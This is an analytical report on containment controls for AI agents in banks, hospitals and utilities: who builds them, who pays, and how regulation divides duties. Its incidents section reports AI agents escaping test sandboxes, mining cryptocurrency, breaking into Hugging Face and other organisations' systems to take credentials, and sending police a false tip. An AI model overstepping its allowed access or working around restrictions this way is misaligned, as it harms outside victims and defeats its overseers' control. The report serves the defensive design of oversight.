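# Obstacles to deploying AI containment in regulated industries: who implements it, who pays and who sets the standards

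## What an AI containment layer is and who is involved

An AI containment layer is the set of controls that an organisation puts around an AI agent to limit what the agent can reach, do and damage. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as opening files, querying databases, sending messages and moving money, with little step-by-step human direction. The controls sit outside the model, so they stay in force whatever the model outputs. The six parts of the layer are isolation, identity and permissions, approval of actions, monitoring, logs and shutdown.

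Most of this is established practice. Security teams have kept risky programs in sealed machines and given staff limited accounts for decades, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint publication of six national agencies, advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. Agents are harder to contain because they work out their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything they will try. Containment is harder still in a regulated industry (one whose firms need a licence or answer to a dedicated supervisor, such as banking, health care or energy) because no single organisation controls all six parts.

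### A payment agent and the parties around it

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to an order, prepares the payment and releases it. Four organisations are involved. The developer trained the AI model. The vendor built a payments product on that model and sold it to the bank. The cloud host owns the machines the product runs on. The bank is the deployer, meaning that it runs the agent in its own business. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells a finished product directly, but the four-way split is common enough to plan for.

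Each of the four parties knows and controls different things. The developer can retrain the model but does not know who the bank's suppliers are. The vendor writes the code that carries the model's requests to the bank's systems, and the host controls the underlying network. The bank knows what a normal payment looks like but usually cannot change the model or inspect the vendor's code.

Other parties influence the containment layer without building or running it. A sector regulator, here the banking supervisor, can demand controls and penalise a bank that lacks them. A standards body publishes specifications of what a control must do, which are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires them. An outside auditor checks that the controls exist and work as claimed. An insurer takes on part of a possible loss for a premium, and can make containment a condition of cover. The suppliers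 and the bank's customers can lose money when a payment is misdirected, but have no say in these arrangements.

### The six parts

Isolation comes first. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a sealed virtual machine, and every connection it tries to open passes through a gate that drops anything not bound for a destination on a permitted list. The payment agent's list would contain only the invoice store, the supplier database, the payment system and the developer's model. The host supplies the sealed machine and the gate, but somebody at the vendor or the bank has to write the list. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba had tried, during a security test, to upload a test file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no route out, according to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Outside researchers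 thought a quirk of training was a more likely cause than espionage, but Cohere did not need to know the cause for the isolation to protect it.

Isolation is too coarse to address most of a bank's concerns, because a payment agent has to reach the payment system to be useful. Identity and permissions limit what the agent can do once it has access. The agent has its own credential, separate from any employee's, and the permission check considers that credential, the requested action and the record involved before allowing or refusing the request. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the rights its task needs. A payment agent might be allowed to read invoices and draft payments but not to change a supplier's bank details. The vendor has to build the product so that each agent has a distinct identity. Only the bank can say which rights the job requires, and it has to review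 them as the job changes.

The third part, approval, requires a person's consent for actions that the agent is permitted to take but where a mistake would be too serious. It checks each proposed action and its details (payee, amount, invoice) against a rule for which actions need consent, and holds those that do until someone accepts or rejects them. The bank might let small payments to known suppliers through and hold anything above a set sum or to a new account. The vendor builds the hold mechanism, and the bank sets the thresholds and names the approvers. The bank should never let the agent decide when approval is necessary.

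Monitoring means watching the agent while it works. A monitor takes in the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software), outputs, network traffic and, where the developer makes it available, the reasoning the model writes out before acting. It checks these against fixed rules or the agent's usual pattern, or passes them to a second model for review, then raises an alert or blocks the action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier built by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Monitoring is harder to set up with four companies involved because the host sees traffic, the vendor sees tool calls, the bank sees payments, and the developer may be the only one holding the full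 reasoning. A bad payment may look odd only to someone who can see two of these at once.

Logs record the same events for later review, showing which agent acted, when, on what data and with whose approval. The vendor has to build logging into the product, and the bank has to decide where to store the logs and how long to keep them. The agent should not be able to alter the logs, because a faulty agent could then erase the evidence of its fault. A log cannot stop an action by itself, and its value depends a good deal on how soon somebody reads it.

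Shutdown begins with an alert or a person's command. It stops the agent, withdraws its credentials and leaves unfinished work in a known state. If the bank cuts the agent off halfway through a batch of 400 payments, staff need to know which ones have already gone out. The vendor and the host build the switch, and the bank decides who may use it and how people will do the work by hand while the agent is off. OpenAI describes one shutdown rule in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. That may suit a research laboratory, but a payment agent could release a great deal of money in half an hour, so a bank would probably want to pause first and investigate afterwards.

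### Why training and policy do not count as containment

Developers also train their models to behave well, which changes what a model tends to do. This training is separate from the containment layer, which limits the damage when a model behaves badly anyway. Either can fail without the other. OpenAI separates the two in its account of what went wrong in July 2026, listing misaligned behaviour learned in training as one set of causes and absent safeguards as another.

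Containment also differs from written policy. A bank's rulebook may forbid payments to unverified suppliers, and the vendor may copy that rule into the model's standing instructions, but neither step stops a payment. The rule becomes containment once the payment system itself rejects any account that no employee has verified. Policy still matters because it sets the thresholds and permissions, and training helps because a well-trained model will set off fewer alarms. But a vendor that describes how well aligned its model is when a bank asks about containment has not answered the question.

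### The incidents that raised demand in 2026

Banks could have asked for all six parts years earlier. The situation changed in 2026, when AI developers, who know these models best, admitted in a series of disclosures that they had failed to contain them.

The earliest case, described in *Let It Flow* (2025), involved a team affiliated with Alibaba that was training a programming agent called ROME. It drew wider attention in March 2026 through coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Early one morning, the firewall at Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the team's training servers, flagged a burst of security violations coming from them. The team's own training data had given no warning. The team first assumed the cause was a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. It then compared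 the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the violations coincided with the agent's actions. Without being instructed to, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The team itself bore the damage, in higher computing costs and legal exposure.

OpenAI's case was much larger and harmed another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models reached the internet through a shared internal service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data and credentials for internal systems. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first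 statement. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from about 10 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent getting disallowed internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of those observations and let testing resume. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

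The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three organisations whose real systems Claude models had entered without authorisation. In the most serious case, the models took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

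The break-ins resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing partner that had built the environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the open internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic concedes that both could have checked the connections before starting or read the logs more closely. Both companies specialise in this work. A deployment involving a bank, a vendor and a cloud host has more boundaries between organisations where a similar misunderstanding could occur.

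Anthropic's October disclosure concerned smaller incidents, perhaps more familiar to a bank. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In the best-known case, on 18 July, a model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The only barrier was a written list of prohibitions. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

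The tip went to a spam folder and no detective acted on it. Anthropic discovered it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

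In all of these cases somebody had a record of what the agent was doing, but no person or program with the authority to stop the run was reading it in time. Business buyers drew a similar lesson. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), which also lists cases at Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Chinese developer Moonshot, argues that safety test results are no longer enough for companies connecting agents to databases and financial software. It says they also need to know what the agent might do once connected and how fast they can stop it. This concern does not necessarily lead to purchases.

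### How far the incidents apply to a bank or a hospital

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba cases all arose in the developers' own training, testing and internal use. None involved an agent working in a bank, hospital or utility, so they are indirect evidence about those places, and some are weak evidence. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the four victims in Anthropic's cases happened during exercises in which the developer had asked the model to attack something, with the usual safeguards off. For that reason, Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour in its cases is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI later repeated the kind of test that had gone wrong, but added the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

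The other two cases are more relevant to a bank. ROME was learning to program and the Philadelphia model was practising on web pages. Nobody had asked either to attack anything, but each did something its owners had not foreseen and did not want. A bank should expect roughly the same kind of failure from a payment agent. While doing legitimate work, the agent may take a wrong action that nobody thought to forbid.

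Containment is also harder for a bank in one respect, because the payment agent needs a way out of its environment to release money, while a test environment can, in principle, have none. Isolation can therefore do less for the bank than it could have done for the laboratories, and the bank has to rely more on permissions, approval and monitoring. These controls depend on knowledge of the bank's own business that neither the developer nor the vendor has.

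## Dividing the work between developer, vendor and deployer

The bank cannot install all of these controls itself, even if it has the knowledge they depend on, because most of the mechanisms are inside software that other companies wrote.

### What each party can see and change

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft discharge letters and send them to family doctors. The staff know that one patient is a colleague whose file hardly anyone should open, and that another has left a violent partner, so her new address must not appear in any letter. The vendor cannot know either fact, and the developer may not know that the hospital is using its model. But if the vendor built the product to log in to the records system with a single account that opens every file, the hospital can do little with what it knows. It can reject the product or ask for a better one, but it cannot add the missing permission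 check itself.

The developer could not do the whole job either. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its requests), the tools and the environment. Anthropic argues that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo good training. A developer has an interest in spreading responsibility this way, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, three legal scholars who do not sell models, agree. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they argue that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. They also think some jobs are best left to the developer. For example, changing the model once so that it does not reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every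 vendor to build its own filter.

The table shows how the work on the layer's six parts is divided among the parties. "Answerable" means owing a duty to a regulator; other rules govern compensation after harm. Because these duties vary by country and sector, the last column uses only the EU AI Act, in the amended text of July 2026 reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That column assumes that the agent is "high-risk" under the Act and that the vendor put it on the market.

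| Part | Who can act | Who has the information | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Host supplies the sealed machine and gate; vendor or deployer writes the permitted list | Vendor knows what the product must reach; deployer knows which of its systems are sensitive | Vendor, for secure design |
| Identity and permissions | Vendor builds separate agent identities; deployer grants the rights | Deployer | Vendor, for secure design; deployer, for following the instructions |
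| Approval | Vendor builds the hold; deployer sets thresholds and names approvers | Deployer | Vendor, for making oversight possible; deployer, for assigning competent people |
| Monitoring | All four parties, each on its own systems | Split: reasoning (developer), tool calls (vendor), traffic (host), effects on the business (deployer) | Deployer, for watching the agent in use; vendor, for following up problems after sale |
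| Logs | Vendor builds them; vendor or deployer stores them | Whoever stores them | Vendor, for automatic logging; deployer, for keeping the logs it controls |
| Shutdown | Vendor and host build the switch; deployer gives the order | Deployer knows what work is unfinished; another party may notice the fault first | Vendor, for a working stop function; deployer, for suspending a risky system |

The mismatch is widest in monitoring. The deployer has to watch the agent, but it can see only what happens in its own systems unless the other three companies share their information. With permissions, the deployer knows what access the agent should have, but can set it only as finely as the product allows. If the payment product has a single setting for access to the supplier database, the bank cannot let the agent read a supplier's account number without also letting it change that number.

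Under the rule on logs, a deployer must keep only the logs under its control, so a bank that leaves them all with the vendor has fewer to keep and fewer to examine after a bad payment. The last column omits the host, which may be able to cut an agent off faster than anyone else, though other laws may regulate it. It also omits the developer, whose duties under the Act concern the model and the information the developer passes on.

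### How the Five Eyes guidance sorts the work

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides its recommended practices into four chapters, each of which opens with a note on its intended audience. The design chapter is mainly for developers, and the development chapter is for developers and vendors. The deployment and operation chapters are both for vendors and operators, the agencies' word for deployers. According to each note, the remaining parties may also want to consult the chapter, for instance when choosing a product.

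Vendors are therefore part of the main audience for three of the four chapters, while operators have no chapter of their own. Everything addressed to a bank is also addressed to its vendor. The labels also overlap, because the "developer" in the guidance is whoever builds the agent, and for the payment product that would mostly be the vendor.

The overlap matters when the work has to be assigned. Three chapters address logging, with recommendations to build it in by default, prevent agents from writing to the logs, and maintain the logs and monitor them in real time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners leave "system designers or operators" to decide when an agent needs a person's approval. A vendor could therefore leave the approval thresholds for the bank to set, while the bank assumes that the product came with sensible ones.

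The agencies leave such questions to organisations, telling them to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies and to assign responsibility clearly for errors the system causes. They probably had no alternative, since cybersecurity agencies cannot rewrite contracts between private companies. But a bank's internal policy binds only the bank, so even if it names the employee who owns the risk of a wrong payment, it cannot oblige the vendor to hand over the records that would explain the error.

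One of the agencies' scenarios shows why those records matter. Three agents work together to approve payments, one planning, one retrieving information and one executing, and a payment goes wrong. Each agent had a narrow task and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. If the agents came from different vendors, each vendor would have reason to suspect the others.

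The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and extending their access in stages. Releasing money is hardly such a task. A bank that lets an agent do this on its own can still use the recommended controls, but it has gone beyond the uses the agencies recommend.

### Whether the cloud industry's answer carries over

The cloud computing industry had a similar argument years ago. When companies first moved their systems onto rented machines, it was unclear whether the host or the customer should be responsible for a break-in. The industry made each responsible for its own part, an arrangement that became known as the shared-responsibility model.

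Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains how a company and its cloud host divide the work of security. A company that runs all its own hardware and software is responsible for securing all of it. When it moves to the cloud, the host takes over part of that work, and how much depends on the type of service. A customer that rents bare machines leaves the building and the hardware to the host, and secures the operating system, the applications and the data itself. A customer that rents a platform for building software leaves the operating system to the host as well. A customer that rents finished software hands over nearly everything, but still decides who gets an account and what data goes in.

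This division works because each side controls the parts it is responsible for, and the boundary between them stays fixed for the life of the service. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends it as a blueprint for AI and compares the company that makes the model to a car manufacturer. The comparison fits agents less well because the manufacturer's product also does the driving, whereas with a car the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes and the driver for the speed. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes the same blueprint but acknowledges that flaws often cut across several layers and also involve the user's behaviour, which makes it unclear who should fix them.

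The most detailed attempt to adapt the model is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. It splits an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and lays down that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI works through a case in which an attacker's text gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database:

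- The model's maker is accountable for the model's weakness to such text and for documenting it.
- The cloud platform is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage.
- The company that built the chatbot is accountable for checking inputs and restricting access to the data.
- The deployer is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may reach.

CoSAI expects that without such a split, the model's maker will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame its customer and the application team will blame the model. The split helps the parties work out which controls failed and who repairs each one, but it leaves four parties accountable for one leak and does not settle how they divide the loss.

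The scheme works less well as agents become more independent. When a person starts every action, CoSAI holds the deployer primarily accountable for what the agent does. Once the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, accountability for its behaviour shifts to the company that built the application. When people step in only for exceptions, the supplier of the agent platform shares that accountability, and the deployer remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and the rules for human intervention.

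Under this scheme, a bank that stops approving each of the payment agent's payments and reviews only exceptions shifts accountability towards its suppliers by changing one of its own settings, perhaps without telling them. Vendors are unlikely to accept that without a say over the setting. Cloud customers cannot shift responsibility so easily. "Shared" accountability at the top of the scale is also hard to reconcile with the rule that exactly one party is accountable.

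The number of parties also makes the work harder to divide. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, already had a matrix for AI services in general that divides 247 control objectives among five roles in the AI supply chain. The alliance accepts in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) that agents raise questions beyond the matrix's scope, because they hand work to sub-agents, keep memory between tasks and use tools belonging to other organisations.

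The cloud model therefore fits some controls better than others. It suits isolation, where the host controls the machine and the gate. It is weaker for approval and shutdown, where one party holds the authority and another built the mechanism. CoSAI has the application's builder provide the override and the deployer set the policy for using it. Its sample policy requires a halt within about ten seconds of a safety violation, on the authority of an incident commander. Ten seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and make a considered decision, so the halt would have to be automatic, and the bank would be relying on the vendor's code when the bank is supposed to be in charge. A bank can still use these frameworks as a checklist when buying, since a blank or shared entry shows where the contract needs a clause.

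### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Industry frameworks are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding and gives companies duties according to their role. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For the payment product, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The developer falls under separate rules for general-purpose models.

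Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so it covers an agent that screens loan applications. It probably doesn't cover an agent that only pays suppliers, like the one in this report's main example, so the bank would have few duties under the Act for that agent.

The vendor of a loan-screening agent must design it so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. The vendor must also ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and supply instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the agent and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health,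 safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A bank meets the basic monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial-services law, so those rules determine what counts as adequate monitoring.

Under the Act, providers must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers to carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry them out. That may slightly overstate the gap, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and the Act refers to their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement some. But how much they must do depends largely on what the provider wrote, and a provider competing for customers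 has little reason to write demanding instructions.

The vendor must explain how the agent behaves and where it fails, but this requires detailed knowledge of a model that another company trained. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that the Act requires developers to disclose too little for hands-on oversight of agents.

A deployer can also become a provider and take on the provider's full set of duties. This happens in three ways:

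- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third route is the easiest to take by accident. If a bank buys a general office agent to summarise documents, and a year later its lending department uses the agent to rank loan applicants, the bank has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have duties covering design work done by another company.

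The original vendor must then help. The July 2026 amendment specified that this includes providing technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Vendors have good reason to do so, because under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material shows such uses to be feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that excludes high-risk uses thoroughly may escape both the provider's duties and the duty to help. The bank in the example would then hold all the obligations, with no statutory right to the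 documents it needs to meet them.

The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Because of the requirement, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, advises companies that integrate or modify other firms' AI systems to review their contracts.

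The written agreement is nearly the only way the Act binds many tool suppliers, because they are neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the hardest part of the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different actors and nobody sees the whole risk. They doubt that the voluntary model contract terms the EU's AI Office may publish will be enough. The duty to agree in writing also applies only between the provider and its suppliers, so a bank that remains only a deployer must negotiate any such access for itself.

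### Ownership inside the firm

The knowledge and authority the bank needs are also spread across its own departments. For the payment agent, the business owner is probably the head of the payments department, who knows which suppliers are real and what a normal invoice looks like. The security team issues the agent's credential and watches the alerts. The risk function decides how much loss the bank will tolerate and challenges the payments department's choices. Internal audit later checks independently that the controls worked. Banks call this arrangement the three lines, in which the business manages its own risks, the risk function oversees the business, and audit checks both. The security team's place in this arrangement varies from bank to bank.

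Agents make the second and third lines' work harder. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* (2026) reports a discussion among risk and AI practitioners from financial institutions in New York, held with the network-equipment company Cisco. They doubted that the usual register of approved models could capture agents that staff configure for themselves. A tool may start as a research aid, become routine and end up shaping a decision without anyone having submitted it for approval, and risk and audit staff cannot check an agent they do not know about. The text is sponsored and its speakers are anonymous, so it is evidence of what worries some practitioners but weak evidence of how common the problem is.

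One remedy is to give every agent a single owner. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. Singapore's government framework for agents similarly advises tying an agent to a supervising user or department that authorises its actions, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that the framework also keeps deploying organisations accountable however many other companies are involved.

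The main arguments for a single owner are speed and attention. A committee cannot decide in two minutes whether to stop a batch of payments. A warning can also get lost when several teams each have part of the information, as happened between two teams at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. An owner whom both teams had to inform might have made the connection.

One of the practitioners in New York had asked whether a firm should treat an agent as a "digital person", with permissions, monitoring and a named owner. But others pointed to processes that combine customer identity checks, fraud signals, product information and messages to clients. A failure in such a process may not come from any one part, and no single executive runs all the parts. These practitioners argued that forcing accountability onto one owner often places it on the people least able to control the outcome. The head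 of payments, for example, cannot repair the vendor's permission check and may not have access to the security team's alerts.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of owner. The objection is strong if the owner takes the blame for everything and controls little of it, but much weaker if the owner can refuse to put the agent into service, narrow its permissions and stop it without asking anyone. The security team and the others can still answer for their own components, much like the division of responsibility CoSAI proposes between companies.

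The business owner is the most likely candidate, mainly because the others are less suitable. The security team does not know which payments are legitimate, the risk function would be judging its own decisions, and audit would lose its independence. But the business owner, in this case the head of payments, also gains the most from a faster agent, and the New York practitioners described senior managers pushing for adoption while risk teams urged restraint. The owner should therefore be able to tighten the controls alone but need the risk function's consent to loosen them.

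## Fitting containment into banks, hospitals and utilities

Whoever owns an agent inside a firm has to fit the agent's controls around existing rules and machines. These differ greatly between a bank, a hospital and a power company, and containment is held up at a different step in each.

### Banks

Bank regulators have long had guidance on model risk management, which covers software that produces estimates. Under it, a bank keeps a list of its models, has each one tested before use by people who did not build it, and checks later that it still works. A typical model turns an applicant's data into a credit score, and the bank can compare thousands of past scores with whether the borrowers repaid. An AI agent that makes payments is harder to test this way because it takes actions, and it may reach the same payment by different steps on different days.

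In April 2026 the three main federal regulators of US banks rewrote this guidance and left agents out of it. One of the three is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are new and changing fast, and promises a request for information about how banks use them. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

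In November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a supervisory framework that examiners can use on agents. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new official name for all AI and implies no particular level of ability. The OCC suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of its failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By that test, the payment agent deserves close attention even if its model is modest.

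The framework addresses most of the containment layer. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent, including the data and systems the agent can reach, the actions it can take, and the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. For more consequential agents, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, contain it and keep operating. The framework sets no enforceable requirements and leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement, so a bank can answer every question in it and still not know which answers are good enough.

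State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed insiders who say three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks for better recovery plans.

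The rules on outsourcing fit agents better, because they apply to a bank's suppliers whatever the technology. Under US guidance from 2023, a bank should vet a supplier, negotiate access to information, monitor the supplier's work and plan for the end of the contract, and it remains responsible for whatever it outsources. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required many such contract terms since January 2025. But these rules work through the bank's own contracts, so they cover the vendor of the payment agent directly and the developer of the model mostly through that vendor.

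The vendor's product also connects to the bank's ledger, which may be decades old. Such systems often take instructions from other software through one shared account, so the ledger cannot distinguish the agent from the payroll program and logs both under the same name. The bank can put a newer gateway in front of the ledger to check each agent's identity and pass on only permitted requests. This works, but it gives the bank another system to build and test.

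Containment for a bank's own agents mostly stalls when the risk function has to approve it. The controls are available and no rule forbids them, but the risk function has no benchmark for judging whether they are sufficient. Evident, which tracks how banks use AI, describes the usual result in *How to unchain your agent*. Banks keep their agents to limited, low-risk tasks because they lack a clear framework for how risk changes when software acts on its own.

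### Why some banks block their customers' agents

Banks have been stricter with outside agents. In October 2026, Citigroup and Bank of America joined JPMorgan Chase in restricting these agents' access to customer accounts, as Albu reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Some of Canada's largest banks have also blocked them from online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

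These agents are personal assistants that a customer might ask to check balances, pay bills or move savings. If the customer gives the agent a password, the bank sees a valid login and may not notice that software is using it. The agent then has all the customer's rights, the opposite of least privilege. The bank also has no contract with the agent's maker, so it can't use its outsourcing rules to control the agent. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists credentials and permissions among the open questions. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reports that banks have already found agents they never vetted inside accounts.

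Citigroup's policy suggests a way to limit what agents can do with customer accounts. It bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions on its digital platforms, but customers can still grant certain open-banking providers (companies that fetch account data with the customer's consent) limited, read-only access to account information. An agent that gets its data through such a provider never needs the password and cannot move money.

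Payments are harder. Bank of America is keeping its limits until it has protocols for deciding who is liable when an AI authorises a payment, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. That account of the problem seems right, but Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registry of agents as the solution, which is a reason for caution about the registry.

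Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking agents. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more, which would benefit customers but cost banks money. The security case for blocking payments is strong enough on its own, but a bank that profits from idle deposits has less reason to hurry with the protocols that would let agents back in. It is unclear how much authority US regulators have over companies whose agents manage bank accounts, so they may not push to settle the question.

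### Hospitals

The security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require US hospitals to limit access to electronic patient records to people and software programs that have been granted access rights. They also require a unique identifier for each user, a record of activity in the system and a procedure for reaching records in an emergency. Access control for the agent that writes discharge letters therefore needs no new law. A product that signs in through one account able to open every file is hard to reconcile with these rules, although the software that links older hospital systems often works that way.

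HIPAA also makes it harder to monitor an AI agent in a hospital. The agent's tool calls and written reasoning will be full of patients' names and diagnoses. If the vendor sends these records to the model's developer to check for misbehaviour, it passes on patient data, and each company that handles the data on the hospital's behalf needs a contract accepting duties under HIPAA. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the records in-house, but then the developer, which knows the model best, can't review them.

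Medical devices are also regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Installing monitoring software on an infusion pump, or changing how the pump accepts instructions, alters a product that the FDA cleared in a particular form, so in practice a hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to make the change. The FDA does not normally need to review a change that only strengthens security, but the manufacturer still has to design, test and distribute it, and may have little interest in doing so for a model it stopped selling years ago.

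AI inside the device raises a further difficulty because the software may need to change often. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a plan of future changes in advance, so the manufacturer does not need a new application for each one. This works for changes the manufacturer can foresee and describe. If the device relies on another company's general-purpose model and that company replaces it, the plan may well not cover the new model. The safe course for the manufacturer is then to keep the old version, including any faults the developer has since fixed. Most of this does not affect the discharge-letter agent, since hospital administrative software generally does not count as a device, but it would matter for an agent that adjusted a dose.

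The harder problem is that a control can disrupt service even when it works as intended and stops the agent. In August 2026, Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, published findings from security chiefs in five sectors, including health care and energy. They reported that containment options remain coarse in sectors that run physical operations, where isolating a compromised component often means interrupting service.

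An interruption to the discharge letters is a nuisance, but a secretary can type the urgent ones and the rest can wait. Suppose instead that a hospital has an agent that reads incoming laboratory results and alerts the right doctor to dangerous ones. At three in the morning, a monitor detects that the agent is opening far more files than usual and withdraws its credentials. The cause may be a fault, or a bus crash that has filled the emergency department. Either way, the alerts stop, and a patient with dangerously high potassium may go untreated until someone checks the results.

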